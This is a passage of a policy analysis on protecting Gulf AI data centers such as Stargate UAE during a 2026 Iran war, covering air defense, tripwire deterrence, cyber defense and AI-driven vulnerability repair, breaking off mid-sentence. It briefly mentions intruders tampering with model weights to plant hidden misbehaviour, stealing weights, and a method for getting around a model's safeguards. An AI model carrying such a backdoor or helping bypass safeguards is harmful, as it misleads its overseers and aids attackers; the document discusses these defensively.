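The UAE decides what its own batteries protect, including whether they protect American-owned data centers on its soil. Marks asks in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* whether Gulf states defend data centers as they have long defended refineries and desalination plants, or treat them as commercial real estate. Amazon's sites had no air defenses of their own in March, so they seem to have been treated as commercial real estate. Stargate UAE has a better claim to protection because of G42's link to the national security adviser.

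U.S. commanders deploy American batteries based on American priorities. They keep a critical asset list, which ranks the places they want to protect, and a defended asset list, which covers those they have enough weapons to protect. The area air defense commander uses these lists to assign Patriot batteries, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025).

Civilian sites can get onto the lists too, because American, allied or host officials can nominate places with no military function, which the Army has called "geopolitical assets". Protecting such a place may not help the military campaign, so top leaders have to decide where it ranks. In practice, Abu Dhabi would probably have to ask Washington, and Washington would have to tell CENTCOM which base or port could manage with less protection.

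Guns and jammers are easier to get, because American units can use short-range weapons to protect places that aren't on the lists. But the area air defense commander can take control of any weapon that could serve a higher priority, so an American gun beside the campus might not stay there.

Suppose a drone is heading for the campus and is within range of both an Emirati gun and an American one. The Emirati crew fires under Emirati orders. The American crew may always defend itself, but its right of self-defense doesn't necessarily extend to anyone else. An American base commander may have authority to fire inside a base defense zone, but the zone reaches only as far as the short-range weapons defending the base. If the campus is outside the zone, the American crew needs other orders that allow it to fire. A president's promise to defend the campus wouldn't authorize the crew to fire unless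 its orders already included that promise.

The data center's owner has no formal say over the air defenses. OpenAI and Oracle can lobby both governments, tell the military which substation or cooling plant matters most, and ask for a direct line to the warning network. A few minutes' notice is enough to get staff into shelters and perhaps to save the latest state of a training run.

Owners have more control over what happens after a hit. The Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* (2026) recommends that large computing providers agree to lend each other capacity after a severe disruption. Marks wants Gulf governments to write contracts that let critical AI systems move to allied countries within minutes.

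A company could also ask the host to put air defense into its contract. Such a clause could commit Emirati weapons but not CENTCOM's. The company would have the most bargaining power before signing a lease, which OpenAI had not yet done in September.

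## Do batteries crewed by the patron's soldiers deter attack?

Emirati and American crews can fire the same Patriot interceptor with the same chance of a hit, but an American crew is also a tripwire, because killing its members could draw the United States into the war. A host that could buy its own battery but asks Washington for one with an American crew does so partly for that possibility.

### Schelling's argument

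The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case for tripwires in *Arms and Influence* (1966). His main example was West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, where the Western powers kept up to 12,000 soldiers, about 7,000 of them American. These troops could not have held the city against the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote, and he thought their deaths would force the United States to keep fighting. A president who did nothing would damage the country's reputation and face a public that wanted revenge. Glenn Snyder had argued in 1961 that a tripwire serves to commit the patron more strongly than a treaty does, not to reveal an attack, which everyone would notice anyway.

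Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, define a tripwire force as one too small to stop an attack or slow it much. A missile battery doesn't quite fit this definition because it can destroy most of a small salvo, even though its crew is tiny.

A battery is easier to avoid than a garrison. The Soviet army couldn't have taken West Berlin without fighting the soldiers in it, but a drone aimed at a cooling plant can fly past the battery without hurting anyone. Attackers mainly have reason to hit the crew when they need to blind the defense first, as Iran did in Jordan. They can also try to avoid killing American civilians. The IRGC told employees of American technology companies to leave their workplaces. Whatever its purpose, that warning made a strike on a data center less likely to kill Americans and so less likely to provoke Washington.

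### How denial and punishment combine

Take the attacker from the earlier example, who values the destruction of a site at 10 and would lose 30 if the patron retaliated. Let d be the chance that the battery stops the attack and q the chance that the patron retaliates. If the patron would retaliate even for a failed attack, attacking doesn't pay when

q × 30 > (1 − d) × 10

To deter an attack, q has to exceed about 33 percent without a battery but only about 7 percent with one that stops 80 percent of attacks, so good defenses can deter an attacker who doubts the patron's threat.

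But suppose that the patron retaliates only when a weapon gets through. The attacker's expected loss then shrinks along with its expected gain:

(1 − d) × q × 30 > (1 − d) × 10

The two (1 − d) terms cancel, so q must again exceed one in three. The battery still protects the site, but it no longer adds anything to deterrence beyond the cost of the wasted weapons. Its deterrent value therefore depends heavily on whether a president would bomb a country over missiles that hit nothing.

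### What the historical studies found

Reiter and Poast think that small tripwires do little to deter, partly because soldiers' deaths may not make the patron fight. Attacks on American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993 led to withdrawal. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 Americans, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation against Germany. They also think an attacker may accept the risk that the patron will fight if it can finish its attack before reinforcements arrive and leave the patron facing a much harder fight.

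They also dispute Schelling's example of the West Berlin garrison. Archives opened since the 1960s show no Soviet plan to invade West Berlin, so they argue that the garrison had no attack to deter.

Korea is the best case for skeptics of small tripwire forces. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim told him up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin declined. By that September, North Korea estimated that only 500 to 2,400 American troops were left. American officials recognized that such a force was just a tripwire. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim had promised him victory within days.

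The case supports Reiter and Poast's view that numbers matter, but they acknowledge that the American withdrawal was not enough by itself to cause the invasion. The United States did go to war for South Korea, but Stalin had wrongly thought that Kim could win before the Americans arrived.

An attack on a data center is even quicker than the one Kim promised. The attacker doesn't need to hold any territory, and once the cooling plant is on fire, the patron can't undo the damage by sending reinforcements. That strengthens their argument against relying on a tripwire. They recommend a force that can change the outcome of the battle, and a well-supplied battery fits that description.

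Other research finds more deterrent value in forces abroad. Using data since the Second World War, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), in *Being There*, find that deterrence fails less often when more of America's military strength is on an ally's own territory, and more often when that strength is nearby but outside it. This suggests that troops in Abu Dhabi would deter attack better than ships in the Arabian Sea. But the study measures the overall distribution of American power, so it doesn't show how much a single battery adds. A University of Chicago dissertation, *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), argues that even a small force commits the patron, because nationalism makes an attack on its soldiers hard to ignore.

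### Do soldiers' deaths raise support for war?

Survey experiments can test that claim about public opinion. In *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018), the political scientists Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave recruited 1,200 people online and showed each of them five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They randomly varied 15 features of the scenarios, including the number of American troops in the attacked country, to estimate how much each feature changed support for American intervention.

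| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand American troops present | No troops | About +3 |
| Tens of thousands of American troops present | No troops | About +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the United States | No treaty | About +5 |
| UN Security Council approval | No approval | About +5 |
| Roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | About −6 |
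| Probable failure | Almost certain success | About −15 |
| Several thousand American casualties expected | Several hundred | About −8 |
| More than 10,000 American casualties expected | Several hundred | About −17 |

Tens of thousands of troops raised support no more than a few thousand did, which is encouraging for deterrence with a single battery. But both effects were small compared with those of fear of losing or of heavy casualties. In these scenarios the aggressor had not directly attacked the American troops, so the experiment tested the effect of their presence but not of their deaths.

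Musgrave and Ward then ran two experiments in which the troops did come under attack. In *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) they report that such attacks increased support for escalation "only modestly". The increase seemed to come more from a wish for revenge than from concern for America's reputation.

A later experiment found an effect of similar size. In July 2024 the research organization NORC asked 2,000 Americans and 700 former policymakers to imagine that China had attacked an American aircraft carrier near an ally, according to an account republished by Vandenbroeck. Half read that 250 sailors had died, and the other half read that nobody had. Support for a counterstrike was 57 percent among those who read about deaths and 51 percent among the rest. That six-point gap is uncertain. If the survey's three-point margin of error applies to the whole sample, the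 margin on the difference between the two halves is also about six points.

The two teams disagree about motives. Only 36 percent of the public in the carrier survey called revenge a very important factor, while 53 percent of those who supported a counterstrike after the deaths said America's reputation required one.

About half of the respondents wanted to retaliate even when no sailors had died. The attack on an American warship may have been enough provocation, and deaths added little support for retaliation. Neither team asked about a commercial building bearing an American company's name or a missile battery next to it, so it is unclear whether the public would treat those more like a carrier or foreign property.

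Polls are also a poor guide to what a president will do. Reiter and Poast cite work by Rachel Stein, who finds that a vengeful public gives willing leaders support they can call on for war but doesn't push reluctant ones into it. Party politics also affects the decision. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (2023) points out that no government can make a commitment permanent, even by stationing troops. The deaths of a crew would give a president a reason to fight but wouldn't force the decision, so an attacker has to guess what the president in office wants.

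### Al Dhafra, 2022

The closest precedent for an American battery near Stargate UAE comes from nearby Al Dhafra Air Base, where about 2,000 American personnel were stationed in January 2022. On January 17, the Houthis attacked Abu Dhabi and killed three people at a fuel depot near the base. They had also declared the base a target. On January 24, American crews there fired several Patriots at two incoming missiles, Emirati forces also fired, and neither missile hit the base, according to U.S. Central Command (2022).

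The UAE retaliated with an F-16 strike on a missile launcher in Yemen (The War Zone, *UAE F-16s Strike Ballistic Missile Launcher In Yemen*). Within a week the Houthis fired again. The Americans launched more Patriots on January 31, but initial reports indicated that Emirati missiles had reached the target first (Air Force Times, *US military fired Patriot missiles during Yemen Houthi attack on UAE*, 2022).

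The presence of two thousand Americans therefore did not stop the Houthis from firing at the base, even though the United States had ended its support for offensive operations in Yemen and wasn't itself at war with them. The Houthis may have judged, correctly, that missiles that killed no Americans would bring only more interceptors in response. The (1 − d) terms cancel in this situation. Because the defense worked, we don't know how Washington would have responded if the crew had been killed.

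The same attacks also showed that a host's own crews can intercept missiles. Binnie (2022) reports that Emirati crews made the first two combat interceptions with THAAD that January. One of the UAE's two THAAD systems was positioned to defend the energy industry at Al-Ruwais, so Abu Dhabi has assigned scarce air defenses to an industrial site before.

### Israel, 2024

In October 2024 President Biden sent a THAAD battery and its crew to Israel after Iran attacked the country with ballistic missiles twice that year. Iran warned Washington to keep its forces out of Israel (Baldor, 2024, *US will send THAAD missile defense system to Israel amid Iran threat*). The head of the U.S. Army called the system and its 100 soldiers a clear signal of American support (The Washington Times, 2024).

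Iran may have objected to the battery because it took the tripwire seriously, or equally because it disliked the interceptors. The Pentagon said the battery would defend Americans in Israel as well as Israelis. A small number of American troops had been there for years, so an Iranian missile could have hit Americans even before the crew arrived.

The presence of American crews did not stop Iran from firing at Israel in the June 2025 war, though Iran was by then responding to an Israeli attack. The many interceptors the crews fired were more useful than their presence as a deterrent.

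### South Korea's battery and China

South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American THAAD battery against North Korean missiles. China complained that the radar could reach into its territory, and it retaliated by stopping group tours to South Korea and closing most of the Chinese supermarkets owned by Lotte, the conglomerate that had given up a golf course for the site. The American soldiers at the battery could not deter this economic pressure, and Lotte bore much of the loss. The owner of a compute site who offers land for an American battery could become a target in the same way.

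In 2026 the United States took equipment from the battery for the war with Iran. Early reports said the whole battery had gone, but according to Small Wars Journal's *Part 3* (2026), it is more likely that only parts went, to restore damaged batteries in the Middle East. If so, the remaining soldiers have less to fight with. A crew without enough interceptors or a working radar can do little more for the host than die there, much like Schelling's garrison.

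### Does the 2026 war refute the theory?

Iran attacked Gulf states that hosted American bases on February 28, 2026, and continued for weeks. One of its drones killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. At first sight, this refutes the argument that American soldiers in the Gulf deter attack by serving as a tripwire.

But a tripwire deters by threatening to bring the patron into a war, and the United States had started bombing Iran that same day. An attacker is deterred by the extra punishment it would suffer for attacking. Suppose Iran would suffer 30 units of harm from American bombing whatever it did, and 5 more if it hit a Gulf host. If it valued the hit at 10 units, even certain retaliation would not have deterred it. Iran had also just lost its supreme leader and may have thought Washington had little left to threaten.

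This defense could excuse almost any failure, so the theory needs testing against cases in which the patron was not already fighting. The Houthi attacks of 2022 and the North Korean invasion of 1950 are such cases, and they count against tripwires. Iran's behavior is more favorable to the theory. Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid in June 2025 only after American bombers had struck its nuclear sites, and it denied any part in the 2019 attack on Abqaiq. On November 30, 2026, it again made its threat to the data centers conditional on American military action. Fear of provoking the United States would explain this behavior, but so would having little to gain from striking first.

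The war shows that tripwires are badly suited to protecting data centers in the Gulf, though it does not refute them in general. Iran is most likely to attack a data center during a war that the United States has already joined, and by then the threat of drawing the United States in has lost most of its force.

A patron in that position could still try to deter attacks by publicly promising to spare certain targets, such as Iran's oil terminals, for as long as Iran spares the data centers. Iran tried the same kind of bargain in April, when it threatened Stargate UAE to protect its own power plants. The patron's threat depends on what it has not yet bombed, and American soldiers beside the campus add little to it.

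### What a crew costs the patron and the host

Withdrawing American soldiers once they have arrived can suggest that the United States is less committed to the defense. *What's in a Tripwire* (Work 2022) reports that American policymakers have wanted to reduce their forces in Korea since the first troops landed, but presidents who tried ran into delays. The U.S. Army has so few THAAD batteries that commanders need to move them. If Washington said a battery was there to defend a particular campus and then moved it a year later, Iran might take the move as permission to attack. Washington could reduce this risk by describing the battery as part of the defense of the whole area.

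The crew can also attract attacks. RAND research on Russia finds that newly arrived American forces can make their hosts targets of hostile measures. In the Gulf, Iran targeted American radars from the start of the war. A Patriot battery is a lawful target whether or not the data center beside it does any military work. Placing one at the fence could bring missiles and interception debris to a campus that an enemy might otherwise have left alone. The battery should stand some distance from the transformers where its range allows.

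Protection may also make a host bolder, a problem known as moral hazard. Clarke (2023), in *Why Are the Baltic States Reckless Drivers in NATO?*, argues that NATO membership has encouraged Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to provoke Russia. One example is when Lithuania blocked Russian goods on their way to Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic. Lithuania was applying European Union sanctions, so it's hard to blame American protection for that decision.

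In the Gulf, it was the hosts who were drawn into their patron's war. They had lobbied Washington against the war with Iran, and Washington did not consult them before it began, according to Responsible Statecraft. They reportedly had no seat at the talks that produced the April ceasefire either. A battery crewed by American soldiers would have given them no say over the war. A host could reasonably ask for a promise of consultation before accepting such a battery.

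The technology companies are a more likely source of moral hazard. If OpenAI and Oracle expect American soldiers to protect a cluster, they have less reason to pay for concrete and spare transformers, or to build somewhere safer. The United States could require those measures before sending soldiers.

The worst case for the patron is being drawn into a war over damage to a building. A drone aimed at a cooling unit might accidentally kill several soldiers in a nearby launcher crew. The president would then have to choose between bombing a country over an accident and showing that it can kill Americans without being punished, even though the original damage was a few days of lost computing. A more convincing tripwire makes that choice harder to avoid.

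### Harding's alternative

Emily Harding of CSIS proposed a deterrent threat that needs no soldiers at the site. The United States would announce that it regards an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on itself. It would not list the companies, so that the policy could cover many of them without limiting the government's options, and it would respond to the first test of the policy with "decisive force".

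This would cost far less than a battery and put no crew at risk. It could also cover an ordinary Amazon building in Bahrain, which is unlikely ever to get a Patriot battery. But it can't stop an incoming attack, so its deterrent effect depends on whether attackers believe it.

The threat is harder to believe when the policy doesn't say which companies it covers. A government can make a verbal threat more believable by making it embarrassing to abandon, but a policy that names no company lets it decide later that a damaged warehouse was not critical. If the policy named every company, one unanswered attack would weaken the promise for all of them, and American technology firms have offices and equipment all over the world. A government would do better to name a few large sites, say what kind of damage would trigger a response, and privately warn the likely attacker what it would lose.

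Harding wrote in March 2026, when the United States was already bombing Iran. Iran struck Amazon again in April and July. Even if Washington had adopted the policy, it might not have prevented those attacks because, like a tripwire, it is weaker once the patron is at war. It is more likely to deter a state that is at peace with the United States and wants to stay that way.

Harding also wants Washington to share more intelligence with the companies and to consider acting as a backup insurer if private policies don't cover acts of war. Responsible Statecraft reports that insurance for Gulf projects has become much more expensive. A government guarantee could lower that cost even if Iran were not deterred. But unless the premiums reflected the danger, the guarantee would encourage the same risky building as a promise of soldiers.

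## How can cyber defense be extended to allied compute sites?

A patron can help defend an ally's networks without using interceptors or endangering a missile crew. Gulf hosts needed that help in 2026 because Iran attacked their computers as well as their buildings. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, head of the UAE's Cybersecurity Council, told the radio station Dubai Eye 103.8 that cyberattacks on the country had tripled since February 28, to between 600,000 and 800,000 a day. Attackers targeted the energy sector most often, then government and finance.

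Those totals are a poor measure of the danger because they count minor attempts along with serious ones. The most destructive attacks used wipers, programs that permanently erase data. On April 4, the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Wiper Malware Campaign Targeting Multiple Sectors* (2026) warned that a wiper campaign had already hit some organizations. In November, *UAE cybersecurity chief on methods Iran used to target nation during conflict* (Al Shouk, 2026) quoted Al Kuwaiti as saying that the attackers wanted to cause as much disruption as possible. Defenders stopped one attack that tried to destroy data held by major private infrastructure that supports the government, according to *الكويتي* (خليل, 2026), an article in the newspaper Emarat Al Youm. That description of the target would fit a cloud provider, but also other companies.

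### What an intruder could reach

A model's weights are small enough for a thief to send over a network. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. The file is a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, copying it takes

8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours. If the owner limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 10 million bits a second, the same theft takes more than nine days, and someone has a better chance of noticing. That works for a training site, which rarely needs to send out large files. An inference site sends answers to users all day, so a thief can hide more easily in its traffic.

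Administrators' accounts are often the easiest way into a system. An intruder with a stolen account doesn't need to exploit a software flaw and may be able to copy model weights, delete backups and switch off logs. Administrators may also misuse their own accounts. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which breaches by insiders were five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders.

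The software that runs cooling, power and fire suppression gets less attention. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) that an intruder who controlled it "could essentially shut down all those computers." In November 2023, hackers from Iran's IRGC broke into similar equipment, the small industrial computers that ran part of the water system in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff had to run that part of the system by hand, which would be much harder to do with the cooling for a gigawatt cluster.

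An intruder could also use the campus to attack the host's power grid. Software that schedules computing jobs can start or stop thousands of chips together, and the American Security Project warns that this could change a single site's demand by more than 100 megawatts. A sudden swing of that size could cause failures elsewhere on the grid.

An attacker can get around a site's own defenses through its suppliers. A few vendors make most of the cooling controllers and power distribution units, so a malicious update from one vendor could reach many campuses. American companies also buy circuit boards, optical components and liquid cooling equipment from China.

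Theft, disruption and tampering call for different defenses. When a wiper or a cooling failure disrupts a site, the owner knows at once, and good backups limit the damage. Stolen weights can't be recovered, so the owner has to stop the theft while it is happening. Tampering is the hardest to detect. An intruder might alter a model so that it misbehaves in certain circumstances, or keep a way in for later. The Chinese group Volt Typhoon had access to American power, water and communications networks for at least five years, and American officials concluded that it was preparing to disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan.

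The owner can detect some tampering by computing a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and keeping it somewhere else. If anyone changes the weights, they will no longer match the fingerprint. This doesn't help if an intruder corrupted the training data before the model learned from it.

The patron and the host may disagree about which threat to prioritize. Wiper malware that shuts down Emirati banks mainly hurts the UAE, while the theft of an American company's model weights mainly hurts the United States. An American team might therefore guard the model more carefully than the data center's cooling plant.

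### Sharing warnings

The simplest way to help is to share indicators of compromise, which are traces that help defenders recognize an attack, such as the fingerprints of malicious files and the internet addresses attackers use. A site can load these indicators into its monitoring software and search its network for them within minutes.

Host countries can also share indicators of attacks. In July 2022, U.S. Cyber Command published dozens of pieces of malware used against Ukraine, 20 of them previously unknown. Ukraine's security service had supplied them, according to The Record's *Cyber Command shares bevy of new malware used against Ukraine*. Evidence from one victim can protect others who use the same software, at least until the attacker changes the malware.

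Warnings have to arrive quickly to be useful. Help AG, the cybersecurity arm of the Emirati telecoms company e&, found that attackers using AI completed attacks 65 percent faster in early 2026 than before. Fortune (2026) reported that some caused damage less than 40 hours after getting in. A warning that takes three days to clear an intelligence agency would reach those victims too late.

American companies told Harding that the information they get from the government is often "thin, inconsistent, or worse, late," even though many of them employ people with security clearances. Agencies hold back details that might expose their sources, and a warning without details gives a company little to search for. In the same CSIS article, Harding proposes giving these companies priority access.

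A Gulf host that relies on American warnings depends on institutions that had trouble sharing information even within the United States. By late April, a partial government shutdown was in its third month, and the head of an industry group that shares threat information said the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency responsible for this work, had largely stopped communicating. The FBI was still in regular contact with the group's data center members. The law that shields companies from liability when they share threat data with the government had also lapsed in September 2025, and Congress extended it only until September 30, 2026.

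### Hunt-forward missions

Cyber Command also sends teams abroad, when an ally invites them, to search that ally's networks for intruders. It calls these missions "hunt forward" operations and has run them since 2018.

The best-known mission sent Navy and Marine Corps operators to Ukraine in December 2021, in what was then Cyber Command's largest hunt-forward team. The Ukrainian government gave the team access to several networks, according to *Before the Invasion* (2022), an account by the Cyber National Mission Force, the part of Cyber Command that runs the missions. Americans and Ukrainians sat side by side, looked for suspicious activity and dealt with the most serious threats first. The Record reported that about 40 Americans flew in and that the two countries removed dozens of pieces of Russian malware from critical networks a few weeks before the invasion.

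The team did not stop every attack. Russia began destructive cyberattacks in mid-January, about a month after the Americans arrived, and the team helped analyze them. Ukrainian officials partly credit the mission with preventing the disaster Russia intended, but Ukraine had spent years strengthening its systems, so it is hard to say how much the Americans added.

The Americans left days before the invasion and continued to help remotely. A patron might likewise withdraw its cyber team from the Gulf just as the danger grows. A mission is therefore most useful well before a war, with remote access set up before the team leaves.

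The mission to Albania followed Iran's 2022 cyberattacks on the country. A team that arrives after an attack can find out how the intruders got in and whether they still have access, but it can't bring back data they have erased.

Results from most missions are public only as totals. In 2023, Cyber Command carried out 22 missions in 17 countries, which uncovered about 90 malware samples, according to MeriTalk. However, the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *Cyber 101*, an Air Force Reserve explainer, gives almost the same number of samples for all missions from 2018 to 2022. One of the two figures may be a running total, so they are a poor measure of what a single mission finds.

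The supply of teams is limited. If every mission lasted two months, as the Ukrainian deployment did, 22 missions a year would mean

22 × 2 / 12 ≈ 3.7

under way at any time. Unlike an interceptor, a team can go on to another country when it finishes. But while it is in Abu Dhabi it can't be in Taiwan or Estonia.

### Why hosts hesitate

To find an intruder, an American team has to see what is on the network, including things the host might prefer to keep from the United States. Vumetric's *US Cyber Command shored up nine nations' defenses last year* (2022) describes an exchange in which the host gets American tools and intelligence, and Cyber Command gets to place sensors on the host's networks. A host government could reasonably worry about what else those sensors record and whether they stay after the team leaves.

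Publicity is another risk. News of a mission suggests to other attackers that the host's networks have weaknesses, so hosts often ask Washington to delay the announcement, as The Record reported after a mission to Lithuania. Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command launched 22 overseas ‘hunt forward’ missions in 2023* says officials were vague about the missions because of the same concern.

Consent is harder to get at a compute site because the host government doesn't own the network. At Stargate UAE, an American military team would probably need permission from G42, OpenAI, Oracle and Abu Dhabi. The companies' foreign customers might not want the team near their data. A sensible compromise would be to invite the team onto the cooling and power networks, which hold no model weights or customer data, and let the companies' own staff search the rest. The agreement could also set a date for removing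 the sensors.

The UAE also buys American help with cyber defense. In May 2026, the Emirati defense procurement council agreed with Lockheed Martin (2026) to set up a cybersecurity center in the country. An earlier contract, announced in Aletihad's *UAE Cyber Security Council to collaborate with Rilian Technologies, CPX Holding* (2025), brings in technology from Google Cloud and others to protect critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly's *UAE Cyber Security Council and Dell launch cyber security centre* cites analysts who see a wider move toward "sovereign" cyber defense, in which governments keep more control over their own systems. Emirati staff can run these tools without an American team on site, though they still rely on American suppliers for updates.

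### Companies as defenders

Companies did much of the work of defending Ukraine's networks. Harding writes that Microsoft engineers were in constant contact with Ukrainian defenders, and that Cisco helped secure critical infrastructure and trained staff. Ukraine also moved government data to cloud servers inside and outside the country, which protected it from both missiles and hackers.

A cloud company can respond faster than a government because it already runs the systems under attack. If Microsoft finds a flaw in its own software, it can repair its servers in every country without military permission. But it can also stop helping, because no treaty obliges it to continue. In the Gulf, the companies were themselves targets, and Amazon was advising customers to leave when they most needed protection.

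### From a flaw to a fix

AI models can now do most of the technical work of finding and repairing flaws in software. With a cooling controller at a compute site, the process would go like this:

1. The model finds a possible flaw. It reads the controller's code and notices, for example, that the program never checks the length of an incoming message.
2. It proves that the flaw is real. In an isolated copy of the software, it sends a message that is too long and takes control of the program.
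3. It writes a fix, which here means adding the missing check.
4. It tests the fix. It repeats the attack on the repaired copy and runs the usual tests to make sure that the pumps still respond correctly.
5. Someone deploys the fix. Staff update one cooling unit at a time so that the others can carry the load if something goes wrong.

People usually check the finding after the second step, because a mistaken report wastes the time of whoever maintains the software.

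Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives examples of Claude Mythos Preview carrying out the first two steps. Anthropic gave this model to selected defenders in April 2026 instead of releasing it to the public. The model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. At a shared site, flaws like these could let one customer take over servers that others depend on.

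Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that some 50 organizations used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, programs whose code anyone can read and use. The table gives the results as of May 22 for flaws of high or critical severity.

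| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some of the reported flaws went straight to maintainers without an outside assessment. Only 14 percent of all the reported flaws had a patch, partly because many reports were recent. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

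Companies that repaired their own code were much faster. Users of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A campus owner could expect similar speed with software it wrote itself, but would have to wait for the vendor to fix flaws in a cooling controller. The owner should therefore put a deadline for security fixes into the purchase contract.

### Why a fix is cheaper than an interceptor

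An interceptor can protect one site once, while a fix can protect every site that runs the same software for as long as they run it. If developing a fix costs F and installing it costs i at each of n sites, the total is

F + n × i

If a security fix costs $50,000 to develop and $2,000 to install at each of 1,000 sites, the total is $2.05 million, or $2,050 a site. One Patriot interceptor costs nearly twice the total. The United States can also share the fix with both Abu Dhabi and Taiwan, whereas it has to choose which ally gets each missile.

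A hacking tool may also stop working everywhere once a single victim discovers it and shares the fix, whereas Iran can fire a thousand Shaheds of the same design, and shooting one down doesn't make the next one useless. A hacker whose tool has stopped working needs another flaw to exploit, though AI also makes flaws easier to find.

The weakness of a fix is that publishing it can reveal the flaw. An attacker compares the old and new versions of the program, sees what changed and attacks sites that haven't installed the update. If a tenth of the remaining sites install it each day and the attacker needs two days to build a working attack, then

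0.9² = 0.81

or 81 percent of the sites are still exposed when the attacks begin. If half of them install it each day, the share is 25 percent. Software companies usually keep the details of a flaw private for about 45 days after a patch comes out, but this gives less protection against an attacker whose AI model can work them out from the patch.

Installing updates quickly is also risky, because an untested update could stop the cooling just as an intruder could. A site with a spare cooling unit can test the update there first. Skilled staff are the scarce resource for this kind of defense, and a patron could pay for them at sites where the host or a small supplier has too few.

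### Which allies have the models

Anthropic's first partners included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Nvidia. In June the company added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and communications, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

The company did not publish their names. Capital Brief, relaying a Financial Times report, named partner countries including Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom got access. The list, which may have been incomplete, included no Gulf state. OpenAI has given its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a large group of partners for testing, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15 countries*.

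Gulf compute sites benefit indirectly. If Nvidia or Microsoft repairs a flaw, its customers in Abu Dhabi can install the same update as its customers in Texas. But the campus can't work without the Emirati power grid and water system, which also run on local software and settings that no American supplier will check. A patron could better protect the campus by getting the host's utilities into these programs.

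In October, Anthropic replaced its original arrangement with three levels of access, which security teams can apply for. This may make it easier for a Gulf operator to join, if the US government allows it.

### The June 2026 cut-off

On June 12, the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Lawfare notes that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

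The US government issued a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 because officials feared that a way of getting around its safeguards would help hackers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the method had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 100 American and allied cyber experts signed a letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

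American organizations got Mythos 5 back first. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a June 26 letter that gave access to a list of trusted partners, including major American firms and government agencies. The German Marshall Fund dates the model's return to June 30. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1, after 19 days.

The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so defenders still had tools. But a host now has to plan for losing its best model in an afternoon because of a dispute that does not involve it. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggested that foreign customers might learn from the episode not to build their future on American AI. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organizations that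 the government had vetted.

The rules for allies are still unclear. The administration has since drawn up a framework for releasing advanced models but had not published it by October. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis, Conner (2026) lists as one of the unknowns whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A patron that promises cyber defense to a host could settle this by guaranteeing named defenders access to the models, or at least by giving them notice before access is withdrawn.

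Attackers don't face the same uncertainty. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer loses control of the model once the weights are published. The Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights the next month. According to the German Marshall Fund, the most capable Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and American export controls can't reach them.

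A host could also run an open-weight model, which Washington can't switch off. The UAE has the chips to do so, although the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the country has promised the United States to reduce its AI ties with China. It could keep such a model in reserve on isolated servers and use American models for as long as it has access to them. After a cut-off, fixes already installed would keep working, but defenders would need a replacement model to find new flaws and watch the network for intruders.

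## Do attackers turn to hosts that are left undefended?

Target displacement is an attacker's shift from a defended target to a less defended one. Where it happens, a patron that defends one ally makes it safer partly by diverting attacks to another. Unlike a software fix, which every host can install, a Patriot battery in Abu Dhabi can't protect Bahrain. If the battery makes the UAE a less attractive target, Iran may aim at Bahrain instead.

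### A model with two hosts

The simplest model assumes that an attacker can strike once and picks the target with the highest

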